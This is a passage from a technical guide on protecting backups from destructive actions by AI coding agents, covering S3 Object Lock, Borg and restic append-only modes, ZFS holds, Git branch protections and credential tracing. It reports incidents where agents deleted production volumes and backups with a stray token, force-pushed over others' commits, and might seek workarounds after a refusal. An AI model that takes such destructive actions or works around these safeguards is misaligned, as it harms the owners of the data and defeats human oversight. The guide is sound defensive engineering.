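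DeltaBox and Crab don't show the agent what each command changed, information that allowed Claude Code to correct itself in the YoloFS tests. BranchFS was much slower than YoloFS and stopped working after the first kernel build, but those results come from YoloFS's own developers, and BranchFS may have improved since.

### Changes that staging can't hold

YoloFS controls files on one machine, so it can't hold back requests to other machines. It would not have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer the same functions, but the provider would have to build them. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* shows that this is possible when one company controls both the coding tool and the database, since Replit's checkpoints include connected databases as well as code.

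Discarding a YoloFS session drops the agent's changes to local files but not its changes to remote services, which can leave the two inconsistent. For example, if the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the servers are gone, but the state file on the real disk still lists them because YoloFS only staged the update removing them. `yolo abort` also removes a Git commit from the local repository but not from GitHub if the agent has already pushed it. A user who discards a session should therefore check what the agent sent elsewhere.

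Staging also doesn't prevent conflicts between the user's edits and the agent's. YoloFS copies a file when the agent opens it for writing. If the user then edits the original, committing the session replaces the user's version with the agent's. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other tools, and they don't describe a check for this case. Until there is one, users should compare the two versions of any file they edited during the session before they commit.

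The user may still approve a harmful change. A single review at the end may cover hours of work and thousands of files. Reviewers can save effort by looking at deletions first, then at changes to `.git`, settings and files outside the project. YoloFS guarantees that the originals still exist only until `yolo commit` runs, so reviewers could also copy the affected folders to another disk before running it.

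## Append-only and immutable storage

A later command can still delete a backup kept on another disk. Ordinary storage carries out any deletion request with valid credentials, which is how PocketOS lost access to its volume and its backups through a single request. Append-only storage accepts new data from a client but doesn't let that client remove or alter old data. Immutable storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date, either for ordinary users only or for everyone. Both apply their rules when a request arrives, however the agent sent it. The protection in each design depends mostly on who can still remove it.

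### Object storage with a retention lock

Amazon S3 stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets, and many companies keep database backups there. Its Object Lock feature requires versioning, a setting that makes a bucket keep the old version of an object when somebody uploads a new one under the same name. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, each lock applies to one version. A lock can be a retention period, which ends on a set date, or a legal hold, which lasts until somebody removes it.

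Suppose a company uploads a file called `backup.dump` every night to a bucket with a 30-day retention period, and an agent tries to delete the file to free space.

| Request | Response | Effect on last night's backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `backup.dump` without naming a version | 200 OK | S3 puts a "delete marker" on top of it, and the backup stays underneath |
| Delete one version by its ID | 403 Forbidden | None |
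| Upload an empty file called `backup.dump` | Success | The empty file becomes the current version, and the backup stays underneath |

The success code for the first request is easy to misread as permanent deletion. A delete marker hides the object from an ordinary listing, so the agent would probably report that it had deleted the backup, and a user who checked would see no file. Deleting the marker makes the backup visible again. If such a bucket appears empty, listing the object versions will show whether the backups still exist.

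Whether anyone can override the 403 error depends on the retention mode. In governance mode, a user with the permission `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can delete a locked version early by adding a particular header to the request. A script that omits the header fails even with an administrator's credentials, which should prevent many accidents. But Amazon's web console adds the header by default, so an administrator, or an agent operating the administrator's browser, can delete the backup there without adding it. Defaults also vary between providers. According to Storj's *Object Lock*, the account owner and any user with default project access can override governance mode on its service.

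In compliance mode, not even the root user, who has full control of the account, can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period. The only way to delete the version before that period ends is to delete the whole AWS account. A legal hold is weaker because anyone with permission to place one can also remove it.

An agent could also weaken the lock when it uploads the backup. A retention period set on an individual upload overrides the bucket's default, and AWS allows periods as short as one day. If an agent rewrites the backup script to set a one-day period, the company's 30-day default never applies to those files. If a ten-year period is set by mistake in compliance mode, nobody can shorten it, and the company has to keep paying for the storage. The bucket's policy can set a minimum and maximum period. AWS also suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

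### Backup repositories that accept only additions

Borg and restic are open-source backup programs that cut files into chunks and store each distinct chunk once, so a daily backup of a large folder adds only what changed. Both offer an append-only mode for machines that send backups to a server, but they handle deletions differently.

In Borg's append-only mode, `borg delete` still appears to work. BorgBackup's *Additional Notes* explains that Borg records a new transaction marking the data as deleted but leaves the old data on the disk. A log lists the time of each transaction, so an administrator can roll the repository back to an earlier transaction.

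In BorgBackup's example, an attacker gets in at 15:54:00 and deletes every backup. The last good transaction in the log is number 5, at 15:53:52. The next is number 11, at 15:54:23, followed by 12 and 13. Each transaction takes its number from the last file it wrote, so transaction 11 covers files 6 to 11. The administrator first copies the repository as a precaution, then removes data files 6 to 13 and the index files, which Borg can rebuild. That returns the repository to its state just before the attack. If an agent had deleted the backups, the administrator could find the time of the deletion in its session log.

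restic refuses the deletion outright. According to restic's *Rest Server*, the server's `--append-only` option allows new backups but prevents clients from deleting or modifying existing ones. A user in *Restic client deletes data packs during backup command* reported that clients occasionally tried to delete data during an ordinary backup and got a 403 error. The backups eventually succeeded, though some took longer. The server does let clients delete lock files, which restic uses to stop two programs from changing a repository at once.

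restic's refusal gives the user accurate information, but an agent that sees an error may look for another way to delete the backups. Borg gives the agent no error to work around, but the user may wrongly believe that the backups are gone.

Both modes work only if every client goes through the server program. BorgBackup warns that `rm` still works on the repository's files, and a reply in *Creating effective append only backup* makes the same point about restic's data directory. If the repository is on a USB disk or a network folder that the agent can write to, the append-only setting won't stop a recursive deletion.

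On a Borg server, the administrator can attach the append-only option to a particular SSH key, the credential a machine uses to log in. The developer's laptop can then only add backups, while the administrator's key can still delete them. The administrator can also set the mode in the repository's configuration, but anyone who can edit that file can switch it off. Creating a repository through an append-only connection doesn't make the repository itself append-only, so a client with a different key may still have full access.

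### Filesystem snapshots with holds

ZFS snapshots, like the one that saved kingarrrt's Git history, survive an `rm -rf` of the live files, but `zfs destroy` deletes them. A hold prevents this by attaching a named tag to the snapshot. According to OpenZFS's *ZFS-HOLD(8)* (2019), any attempt to destroy a held snapshot fails with the error EBUSY.

Henson (2014), in *deleting zfs filesystems with holds in place*, tested this with both of the command's recursive options, which normally delete a filesystem together with its snapshots. Both failed with the message "dataset is busy". Henson wanted to delete the filesystem and was annoyed that the only way was to list the holds and release each one, but this extra work is useful for protecting a backup. The error message doesn't mention holds, so an agent might start closing programs that it thinks are using the files.

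The root user can remove a hold with `zfs release`, and so can any user who has been given the `release` permission. OpenZFS's *ZFS-ALLOW(8)* lists `hold`, `release` and `destroy` as separate permissions, so an administrator can let a backup account take and hold snapshots but not release them. For copies sent to a second machine, the `receive:append` permission allows ordinary transfers but not forced ones, which can discard newer data at the destination.

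A hold prevents `zfs destroy` from deleting a snapshot, but it doesn't protect the snapshot if the pool, the group of disks that contains it, is lost. OpenZFS's *ZPOOL-DESTROY(8)* (2022) describes a command that destroys a pool and every filesystem in it, and lists no exception for holds. An agent with root access could therefore destroy every held snapshot in a pool with one command. The administrator may be able to recover the pool with `zpool import -D` if nobody has reused the disks.

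### Git servers that refuse to drop commits

A push is a "fast-forward" if the new commit descends from the branch's old commit, so the branch loses nothing. With `receive.denyNonFastForwards` turned on, a Git server rejects every other update to a branch, even if the client uses `--force`. In the earlier example, an agent's amended commit, B, replaced a colleague's commit, C, on the server. With this setting, the server would have rejected B because B doesn't descend from C.

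The agent could then have deleted `main` on the server and pushed B as a new branch called `main`. *Introduce receive.denyDeletes* (Krüger, 2008) added a second setting to Git, partly to close this gap, and a repository needs both settings. Git's documentation says `receive.denyDeletes` makes the server refuse any push that deletes a branch. Krüger also had in mind users without administrative access to the server, who can't use its reflog to undo a deletion.

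Neither setting prevents an ordinary push of a commit that deletes every file. That does little harm, because the earlier commits still contain the files and anyone with a clone can reverse the change.

Only someone with access to the server's configuration can lift these settings. But they apply to the whole repository, so they also block the common practice of rewriting a feature branch before merging it. GitHub and GitLab therefore offer protected branches, which apply similar restrictions to chosen branches. A team can protect `main` and let the agent rewrite its own working branch.

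A repository administrator can remove the protection, and so can an agent whose token has administrative rights. Sometimes an administrator has good reason to lift it temporarily, such as to allow the force-push needed to remove a committed password from the history. It is best to restore the protection immediately afterwards, before an agent's next session.

### Delayed deletion

Many providers offer weaker protection, marking data as deleted and purging it later. An agent with an ordinary credential can still start this process, and the data is lost unless someone intervenes before the purge.

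Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the company's 48-hour deletion delay now covers its API as well as its website. A customer had lost a Postgres database on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) whether any copy remained. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. At least some of Railway's staff therefore knew before the PocketOS deletion that the delay didn't cover the API.

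During the 48 hours, Railway keeps the data but freezes the volume. One user tried to detach a deleted volume and attach it again, but couldn't reach the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's support bot explained that the way to recover it is through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. The bot also said in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody can shorten the wait, which is a strength because an agent can't skip it with an extra option.

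Two days can still be too short a time to keep deleted data. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday and the staff first need the database at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later, the data has already been gone for 16 hours.

The delay also covers only some ways of losing data. On 7 May 2026, after the change, *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reported that a user had accidentally replaced a Postgres volume. The reply said the 48-hour delay applied if the user had deleted the old volume, but offered no such recovery if the user had wiped it. Wiping also deletes the volume's backups, so an agent that wipes a volume may do more lasting damage than one that deletes it.

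Other providers have made similar changes:

- ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default and for up to 60 days if the customer chooses. But the deletion request itself can set the period to zero, so an agent can turn the protection off in the same step.
- Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a 2026 change in which the system takes a snapshot before it deletes a storage volume, then deletes the snapshot later.
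- Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backup vaults with an optional minimum retention period for every backup inside. This is closer to a lock than to a delay.

Deletion delays can be inconvenient. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan couldn't deploy a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards the plan's storage limit. The user asked for a way to force the deletion, but that would also let agents bypass the delay. Railway could instead stop counting deleted volumes towards the limit.

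### How long to keep copies

The retention period must be longer than the time it takes to discover the damage and then act on it. To be certain of having a clean copy, the period must also cover the interval between backups, because the last clean backup may already have been that old when the damage happened.

The table applies this rule to the schedules in Railway's *Backups*.

| Schedule | Kept for | Longest safe time to discover and act | Most work lost from before the damage |
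|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days |

If the damage happens just before a new weekly backup, the last clean copy is almost seven days old and has about 20 of its 27 days left. A company that relied on having the full 27 days could be a week too late.

Suppose that on 1 June an agent runs a faulty script that blanks the phone numbers of customers who haven't ordered for a year. Nobody notices until 10 July, when the sales staff try to call them. The clean daily backups expired by 7 June and the clean weekly ones by 28 June, and every later copy contains the blanks. If the company also made a monthly backup on 20 May, which lasts until 17 August, it can restore the missing numbers from that, except those that customers added or changed after 20 May. If the staff had noticed on 20 August, every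 available backup would have contained the blanks.

Continuous archives reduce the amount of work lost but don't necessarily last longer. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a service that can restore a database to almost any moment within a window. For MySQL, the window is 7 days, and the newest restore point is about a minute behind the live database. For Postgres, the service keeps the last four weekly full backups, and Railway gives the window as about four weeks. But just after a new full backup, the oldest of the four is only 21 days old, so it is safer to plan for three weeks. The archive also isn't immutable. On a single-server database, turning the feature off deletes the archive unless the user removes the deletion step before deploying the change.

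Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user noticed the damage, about one in ten involved late discovery. A company's delay depends on how often somebody looks at the data. If the accounts staff check customer records only at the monthly invoice run, damage could go unnoticed for 31 days. With two more days to act and one day between backups, the company needs a retention period of at least 34 days, so a 30-day lock would be too short.

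In S3, anyone with the right permission can extend the lock on a clean backup or place a legal hold on it with one request. Staff then have as long as they need to plan the repair and don't have to complete a restore before the original lock expires.

### What longer retention costs

The storage cost of keeping everything for a month depends heavily on whether each backup stores only the changes. With a program that does this, such as Borg or restic, a company with 500 GB of data, of which 10 GB changes each day, would need about 500 + 30 × 10 = 800 GB for 30 days of history. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives a price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage, so this would cost about $12 a month. Ninety days of history would need 1,400 GB and cost $21 a month.

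A full copy every night is much more expensive. Thirty copies of 500 GB take up 15,000 GB and cost $225 a month, though compression would reduce this. If the company instead kept seven daily, four weekly and three monthly copies, they would take up 7,000 GB and cost $105 a month. But the gaps between older copies would be longer, so the company would lose more work if it discovered the damage late and had to restore from one of them.

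The 800 GB estimate is for an agent that behaves normally. If the agent rewrites all 500 GB in a day, for example by converting every image to a new format, the next backup could add another 500 GB. In an immutable store, nobody can delete the added data until the lock expires, even if the conversion was a mistake.

Retention locks can expire too early when backups store only changes. S3 starts a bucket's default retention period when it creates each object version. Most of the 500 GB never changes, so the backup program uploads it once and refers to it in every later backup. After 30 days the lock on those chunks expires, although the newest backup still depends on them. An agent with ordinary permission to delete objects could then ruin a backup made the night before. To prevent this, the company has to extend the locks on chunks still in use or periodically upload a fresh full copy, which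 adds at least 500 GB.

### How protected backups still fail

A lock preserves damaged data as well as good data. If an agent breaks a backup script so that it uploads an empty file every night, the bucket fills with locked empty files. Once the last good backup expires and the company's clean-up rule deletes it, only useless copies remain. None of the four designs can detect this. Waldmann (2018), in *questions about append-only mode repository*, called it the fundamental problem for Borg users, who have to make sure they have the backups they need. In Waldmann's view, users can either leave append-only mode on forever and accept that the repository keeps growing, or verify the backups before deleting anything.

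In Borg, routine maintenance can finish what an agent started:

1. On Monday, an agent on a laptop runs `borg delete` on every backup. The laptop's key is append-only, so Borg only marks the data as deleted.
2. That night, the laptop makes a new backup as usual, and nobody notices that the older ones are missing from the list.
3. On Sunday, a scheduled job on the administrator's machine, which has full access, removes old backups and runs `borg compact` to free space.
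4. Borg permanently deletes everything marked on Monday.

BorgBackup warns that automated pruning makes append-only mode pointless in this situation. It recommends running `borg check --verify-data` before pruning to find missing or damaged chunks. But the check may pass even if someone has deleted backups, because a clean deletion doesn't corrupt the repository. The administrator should also compare the list of backups with the previous week's and stop if any are unexpectedly missing.

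Rules about which backups to keep can have a similar effect. If an administrator keeps only the ten newest restic backups and an agent with a failing script runs the backup twenty times in an hour, the next clean-up removes every backup from before that hour, even though the agent never deleted anything. An attacker can do this deliberately. A user in *Locking + append-only mode* worried that someone could fill a repository with empty, backdated backups so that the clean-up would keep those and remove the real ones. *Security considerations in append-only mode*, in the documentation for the restic-compatible program rustic, recommends the `--keep-within` option, which keeps every backup from a given period, such as the last 30 days, so extra backups can't push out the good ones.

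Borg can store the key to an encrypted backup in the user's home directory, so the stray `~/` in Willison's example could delete the key along with the files. The backup would remain intact on its server, but nobody could read it without another copy of the key. Users should keep a copy of the key or password somewhere else, such as in a password manager or on paper.

A backup server's administrator may not have the passwords for the repositories it stores. In *Rest-server --append-only*, the administrator of a restic server wanted to remove old backups, which requires each repository's password, but the repositories belonged to other departments that would not share theirs. This protects the departments' privacy, but the administrator could not help a department that lost its password. Somebody else with both the password and permission to delete would also have to remove the old backups.

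Even a compliance-mode lock depends on the account. An unpaid bill or a provider's mistake can cut a customer off from every backup at once. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account on 19 May 2026. Railway had access to the account again by 22:29, but its disks came back between 23:09 and 23:54, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours. A company with all its backups in the suspended account could not have restored them elsewhere in the meantime. Only a copy in a separate account, preferably with another provider, protects against this.

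### Legal duties to erase personal data

Immutable backups can conflict with data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in some circumstances to have a company erase their data without undue delay. A company can delete a customer's data from its live database at once, but it can't remove the data from a backup locked in compliance mode unless it closes its AWS account.

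The simplest response is to choose a retention period no longer than recovery requires. With a 34-day lock and a rule that deletes expired backups promptly, the customer's data disappears from the last backup about five weeks after it leaves the live database. Whether that is soon enough depends on the law and the circumstances, so a company with sensitive records should find out before it turns on compliance mode.

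During those five weeks, a restore could bring the deleted customer back. To prevent this, the company can keep a separate list of deleted customers' internal ID numbers and remove those customers again after any restore. The list has to be stored outside the database, or the restore will replace it with an older version.

Governance mode lets an authorised person delete a backup early, but S3 deletes only whole object versions, and a database dump is usually one large object containing every customer's data. To erase one person's data, the company would have to delete the entire backup, or upload an edited copy and then delete the original. Doing this for every erasure request would be slow, and each edit could damage the backup.

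A company can also encrypt each customer's records with a separate key. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key, which makes the records unreadable in every backup, including locked ones. But the keys can't be in immutable storage, because the company must be able to destroy them. They need careful protection of their own, because an agent that deleted all the keys would make every backup unreadable.

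The law can also require a company to keep records. AWS says an outside firm has assessed Object Lock for use under the rules of three American financial regulators, which require certain records to be stored in a form nobody can alter. A bank may therefore have to keep a customer's transactions but erase the same customer's marketing preferences. Storing the two in separate backups with different retention periods makes it easier to comply with both duties.

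## Backups the agent's credentials cannot reach

Retention locks stop anyone from deleting a backup for a fixed time. Many backups have no lock, and these are out of an agent's reach only if no token, key or login available to the agent can delete them or change their retention period. A credential in any file the agent can read counts as available, even if nobody meant the agent to use it. PocketOS's backups were within an agent's reach because of a token in an unrelated file.

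A backup's distance from the agent matters much less than whether the agent's credentials can delete it. An agent can delete a backup on another continent if the laptop has a token that allows it. The agent probably couldn't delete the ZFS snapshot used to recover the history in `.git.bak`, even though the snapshot was on the same machine, because ordinary users can't destroy ZFS snapshots by default.

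The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security standards, proposed a similar test. Commvault's *Offline Backup Copies* quotes it as requiring at least one backup destination that is "not continuously addressable through operating system calls". That excludes a plugged-in disk or a network folder, but it doesn't clearly exclude a cloud bucket, where a program deletes files by sending a web request. A test based on credentials is therefore safer.

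### Tracing credentials in a small company

As an example, take a company with one GitHub repository, one Postgres database and one AWS account, which hosts the database. AWS makes nightly snapshots of the database, and a scheduled job writes a nightly dump to a bucket. Once a week, a second AWS account, which a different person manages, copies the latest dump. The agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's username. Someone can trace what it can reach in five steps:

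1. List every copy of the code and the data, including the live ones.
2. Log in as the user the agent runs as and collect every credential on the machine. Common places are `.env` files, `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh`, environment variables, shell history and Git's saved passwords. Programs that stay logged in count too, including the browser.
3. Look up what each credential permits, because its name may be misleading. The dangerous permissions are those to delete a copy, shorten its retention, stop the backup job or destroy an encryption key.
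4. Check whether each credential can be used to obtain others, and repeat until no new ones turn up.
5. Record the results in a table, then remove or narrow the credentials that reach too far.

The fourth step is easy to skip. Many companies have GitHub deploy their software automatically, using a stored AWS key and a workflow file in the repository. Anyone who can push to the repository may be able to edit that file to run a different command with the same key. An AWS administrator's key can also be used to create more keys, and an open email inbox can be used to reset passwords.

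In this company, the stored deployment key has administrator access, so the table might look like this:

| Credential on the laptop | Code on GitHub | Live database | Snapshots | Nightly dumps | Weekly copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password in `.env` | No | Can erase the contents | No | No | No |
| AWS administrator key in `~/.aws` | No | Can delete | Can delete | Can delete | No |
| GitHub token with push access | Can delete branches | Can delete, through the deployment key | Can delete, through the deployment key | Can delete, through the deployment key | No |

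The company has three kinds of database backup, and the agent can delete all of them except the weekly copy. It can also delete every copy of the code, including the clone on the laptop. Replacing both AWS keys with ones that can't delete databases, snapshots or dumps would fix most of the problems in the table.

A good final check is to create a disposable test backup and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. A refused deletion is better evidence that the backups are protected than what a settings page shows. The company should trace what those credentials can reach again whenever someone adds a token or changes a role, because one forgotten login to the separate backup account would give the agent access to the weekly backup.

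### The 3-2-1 rule and advice against ransomware

The best-known advice on backups is the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of any important file, on two types of media, with one copy offsite. Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012) describe it in *Data Backup Options*, a paper for US-CERT, now part of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and credit a 2009 book by Peter Krogh on managing digital photographs. Krogh was writing for people without an IT department, according to McCaffrey, Foster and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving the 3-2-1 backup rule for more resilient data*.

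The 3-2-1 rule specifies how many copies to keep and where, but not who can delete them. A company could claim to meet it with a live database, a set of snapshots and a bucket of dumps in another region, even if one key can delete all three. An early version in the American Society of Media Photographers' dpBestflow *Backup Overview* asked for one copy "offsite (or at least offline)", which treats the two as near substitutes. They give similar protection against a burglar, but an agent with a cloud token may be able to delete an offsite copy that is online.

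In *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), James L pointed out this gap and added a separate rule that at least one backup should be offline at any given time. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, puts the requirement into the rule itself in *IT Backup*, which asks for three copies, one of them offline.

The NCSC wrote its advice mainly against ransomware, in which criminals look for an organisation's backups and try to destroy them before encrypting its data and demanding payment. An agent's accident is easier to defend against in this respect, because the agent usually isn't trying to destroy backups and is unlikely to break into an account it has no login for. But strong passwords and two-factor login, which keep criminals out, do little against an agent already running as an authorised user.

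The most useful recommendation for protecting backups from agents is in NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), which suggests that a backup service refuse destructive requests from every customer account, including those used by administrators and automated programs. The customer and the provider would authorise any exceptional deletion through a separate channel agreed beforehand. This works equally well against a thief with a stolen key and an agent that misuses a valid one.

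The NCSC also wants alerts for any attempt to delete data in bulk, stop backups or change retention, even if the attempt fails. An agent that fails once may try another way.

### How much a shared credential adds to the risk

Shared credentials can matter more than the reliability of each copy. In a hypothetical example, if a company's live database and its one backup each have an independent 1% chance of loss in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

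If there is also a 0.5% chance that an agent destroys both copies with one credential, the total chance of losing both becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 = 0.0051, or about 0.51%. That is about fifty times the 0.01% chance without the agent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared credential.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy in a year |
|---|---|
| Two independent copies | 0.01% |
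| Two copies, with a credential that can delete both | 0.51% |
| Three copies, with a credential that can delete all three | 0.50% |
| Two copies with a shared credential, plus a third out of reach | 0.005% |
| The same, but the third copy has a 10% chance of being unusable | 0.05% |

A third backup barely reduces the risk if it is in the same account, but cuts it a hundredfold if it is stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach it. Even a fairly unreliable backup stored there cuts the risk tenfold. Filters and reviewers help less. If a classifier blocked 83% of the destructive commands, as Anthropic's did in its test, the risk with two copies would fall from 0.51% to about 0.095%, which is still more than nine times the risk with independent copies.

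The calculation assumes that the third copy shares no other weakness with the first two. But an unpaid bill, a lost encryption key or a fault in the backup script could affect all three.

### Backup servers that push and pull

In a push design, the machine with the data connects to the backup server and sends its files. It therefore needs a credential for the server, and the safety of the backups depends on how that credential is limited, for example to only adding data.

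In a pull design, the backup server connects to the machine and copies the files, so an agent on that machine has no server credential to misuse. But the server has a login to the machine. BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* warns that a server logged in as root "could cause unlimited damage to the client".

According to BorgBackup, people commonly use pull mode to back up a remote server to a personal computer. This is the wrong arrangement if an agent runs on the personal computer, because the agent can delete the backups on the local disk and use the saved login to wipe the server. Pull mode protects backups only from an agent on the machine being backed up. To limit the damage that an agent on the backup machine can do to the other machine, the saved login should be able to read the files being backed up and nothing else.

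Some pull designs also lend the machine a credential. In one of BorgBackup's methods, the backup server logs in to the machine and shares access to its SSH keys so that the machine can connect back and send the files. While the server is logged in, some users on the machine can use every key the server has loaded. BorgBackup advises loading a key that works only for the backup, and its example restricts that key to one repository in append-only mode.

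### Separate accounts and vaults

A second cloud account protects backups if it has its own administrators and the production account has no rights over it. If the same administrator login controls both accounts, an agent with that login can still delete the backups.

Some providers sell this separation as a product. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that keeps its backups in an account owned by AWS. The vault always has a compliance-mode lock, so nobody can delete a backup early. The customer can share the vault with another account, which can then restore from it. According to AWS (2025), since November 2025 customers have been able to back up many kinds of data directly to the vault, without paying for a second copy in an ordinary vault.

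An agent with administrator access to the production account could still cause trouble in three ways:

- It could stop new backups. The existing ones would survive but grow older, which is why the NCSC wants an alert when backups stop.
- It could shorten the retention of future backups to the vault's minimum, which can be as low as seven days. A company that needs 34 days should set the minimum to 34.
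- It could destroy the encryption key, if the customer manages one in the production account. AWS recommends using a key that it owns, and says a customer's own key should preferably belong to a different account.

The customer can also lose access to the vault. NCSC treats this as a separate threat, because an attacker who locks a company out of its backups doesn't need to delete them. AWS's remedy is multi-party approval, which the customer must set up in advance. It lets a chosen group of people authorise access to the vault, and they can still do so for a limited time after the account that owns the vault is closed.

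### Offline media

No credential can reach an unplugged disk. The disk becomes vulnerable when someone plugs it in to update it, so the agent shouldn't be running then. James L advises never connecting all the backups at once. The photographers' guide recommends "swappers", two or more disks that take turns, so that one is always unplugged or in another building. ANSSI advises reconnecting offline backups over a network separated from the rest of the system.

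Offline backups are very hard to automate, according to CIS, because a person has to disconnect the copy and store it elsewhere. McCaffrey and colleagues note that people forget manual backups, and recommend at least a script that reduces the job to pressing one button. ANSSI accepts that a company may make offline copies less often than its other backups.

James L describes a cloud equivalent of an unplugged cable, in which the storage refuses connections when not in use and the backup machines have no valid credentials between backups. An agent that found an old key on one of those machines could not use it until the next backup. This setup is harder to check than an unplugged cable because whoever controls the account can reopen the storage.

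### Why a Git mirror can lose everything

Like any replica, a Git mirror copies deletions. KDE, a large open-source software project, nearly lost its code this way. According to an account in the forum thread *The Great KDE Disaster of 2013*, KDE restarted a server on 22 March 2013 after security updates, and its virtual machines came back with damaged filesystems. *Too Perfect a Mirror* (Carewolf, 2013) describes how the mirrors automatically copied the damage, deleting every copy of most KDE repositories. KDE's administrators restored them from another system. Cooksley (2013) reported in *Downtime Notification* that the administrators believed no commits had been lost, but asked developers to push anything missing again.

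An agent that force-pushes or deletes branches on a server can also damage a backup made with `git clone --mirror`. Each update overwrites the mirror's branches with the server's, and an update with `--prune` also removes any branch that is no longer on the server. Git doesn't keep a reflog in such a repository by default, so a user can't look up where the branches pointed before.

Lane (2013), in *Interesting post-mortem on a near disaster with git*, suggested that the Postgres project keep clones that are deliberately a day or two behind. That works if someone notices the damage and stops the next update in time.

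A better method is to save each day's branches under new names. On a machine the agent can't log in to, a scheduled job with a read-only key for the repository could run this command in a bare clone, changing the date each time:

`git fetch origin '+refs/heads/*:refs/backup/2026-10-07/*'`

If an agent force-pushes `main` the next day, the new history is saved under the new date and the old history stays under the old one. The dated names also keep Git's garbage collection from removing the old commits. Since Git stores identical content only once, a year of daily copies takes up little more space than one. The copies include only work that somebody has pushed.

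### Restore tests

In a restore test, or drill, someone rebuilds the data from a backup in a separate place and checks that it works. For the company in the example, a drill might go like this:

1. Create an empty database in a test account with no outgoing network access. Otherwise, the restored application might email real customers or charge their cards.
2. Load the latest weekly copy, using only the instructions and keys that would survive the loss of the production account. Time how long it takes.
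3. Compare the number of rows in the main tables with the number recorded when the dump was made, and find the newest record. Its date shows how much work a real restore would lose.
4. Start the application and look up a few known customers.
5. Load an older backup as well, to check that the retention period is what the company thinks it is.
6. Clone the repository from its separate copy, run `git fsck --full`, and check that it has the latest commits.

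Testing a database backup must include loading the data, because an inconsistent copy can pass every checksum and still fail to load. BorgBackup recommends dumping or stopping a database before a backup, because copying files while the database is changing them may produce an inconsistent copy. For ordinary files, McCaffrey and colleagues suggest recording each file's size and checksum on the day of the backup, then comparing these with the restored files.

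The NCSC's guidance calls for regular backup tests but doesn't set an interval. A company can choose one based on how long it can tolerate not knowing that its backups are broken. If it keeps backups for 34 days and tests once a quarter, a job that fails right after a test could leave it with no usable backup for about eight weeks. Monthly tests would catch the failure before the last good backup expired.

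A restore drill shouldn't use the agent's production credentials. With those credentials, a restore given the wrong database name could replace the live database with last week's copy, and the agent could delete the wrong database when it removes the test one afterwards. If the agent received a login to the backup account for the drill, that login might stay on the laptop.

Another reason is that the drill should show whether the company could recover without those credentials. A restore that works only from the production account doesn't show whether staff could recover if they lost that account. The University of Pennsylvania's IT guidance recommends separate roles for making backups and restoring them. An agent can still help by writing the restore script or comparing row counts, with a login that works only in the test account.

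### What separation costs

| Design | What an agent would need to destroy the copy | Age of the newest copy | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that pulls | A login to the backup server | Usually a day or less | Another machine to maintain |
| Separate account | An administrator's login there | Depends on the schedule | A second set of administrators |
| Locked vault | Nothing works until the lock expires, unless it can destroy the key or close the account | Depends on the schedule | Storage that nobody can free early |
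| Offline disk | Access while someone has it plugged in | Often days or weeks | Swapping disks by hand |
| Dated Git copies | A login to the machine that fetches them | Usually a day or less | Covers only pushed commits |

Recovery from these backups is often slower because the data has further to travel. Downloading a 500 GB backup over a 100-megabit connection takes about 11 hours. Reading it from a disk at 100 megabytes per second takes under an hour and a half, but somebody first has to fetch the disk. Restoring from a snapshot in the production account avoids both delays, so those snapshots are still worth keeping for ordinary mistakes.

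The copy that the agent can't reach can then be made less often. In the example, if an agent drops a table, the company loses at most about a day of work, because the nightly dump survives. If the agent deletes everything in the production account, the company has to use the weekly copy and could lose seven days of work. Making that copy every night would cut the loss to one day, and the main added expense would be storage.

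Having separate administrators can be hard for a company with three employees. If only one person has the login to the backup account, the company may lose its backups when that person leaves or loses a phone. McCaffrey and colleagues warn of a similar problem at universities, where files can disappear when the account that owns them is deleted. The company should own the account, and two people should have their own logins to it. If neither can get in, they can use a recovery code printed on paper and kept in a safe, where no agent can read it.
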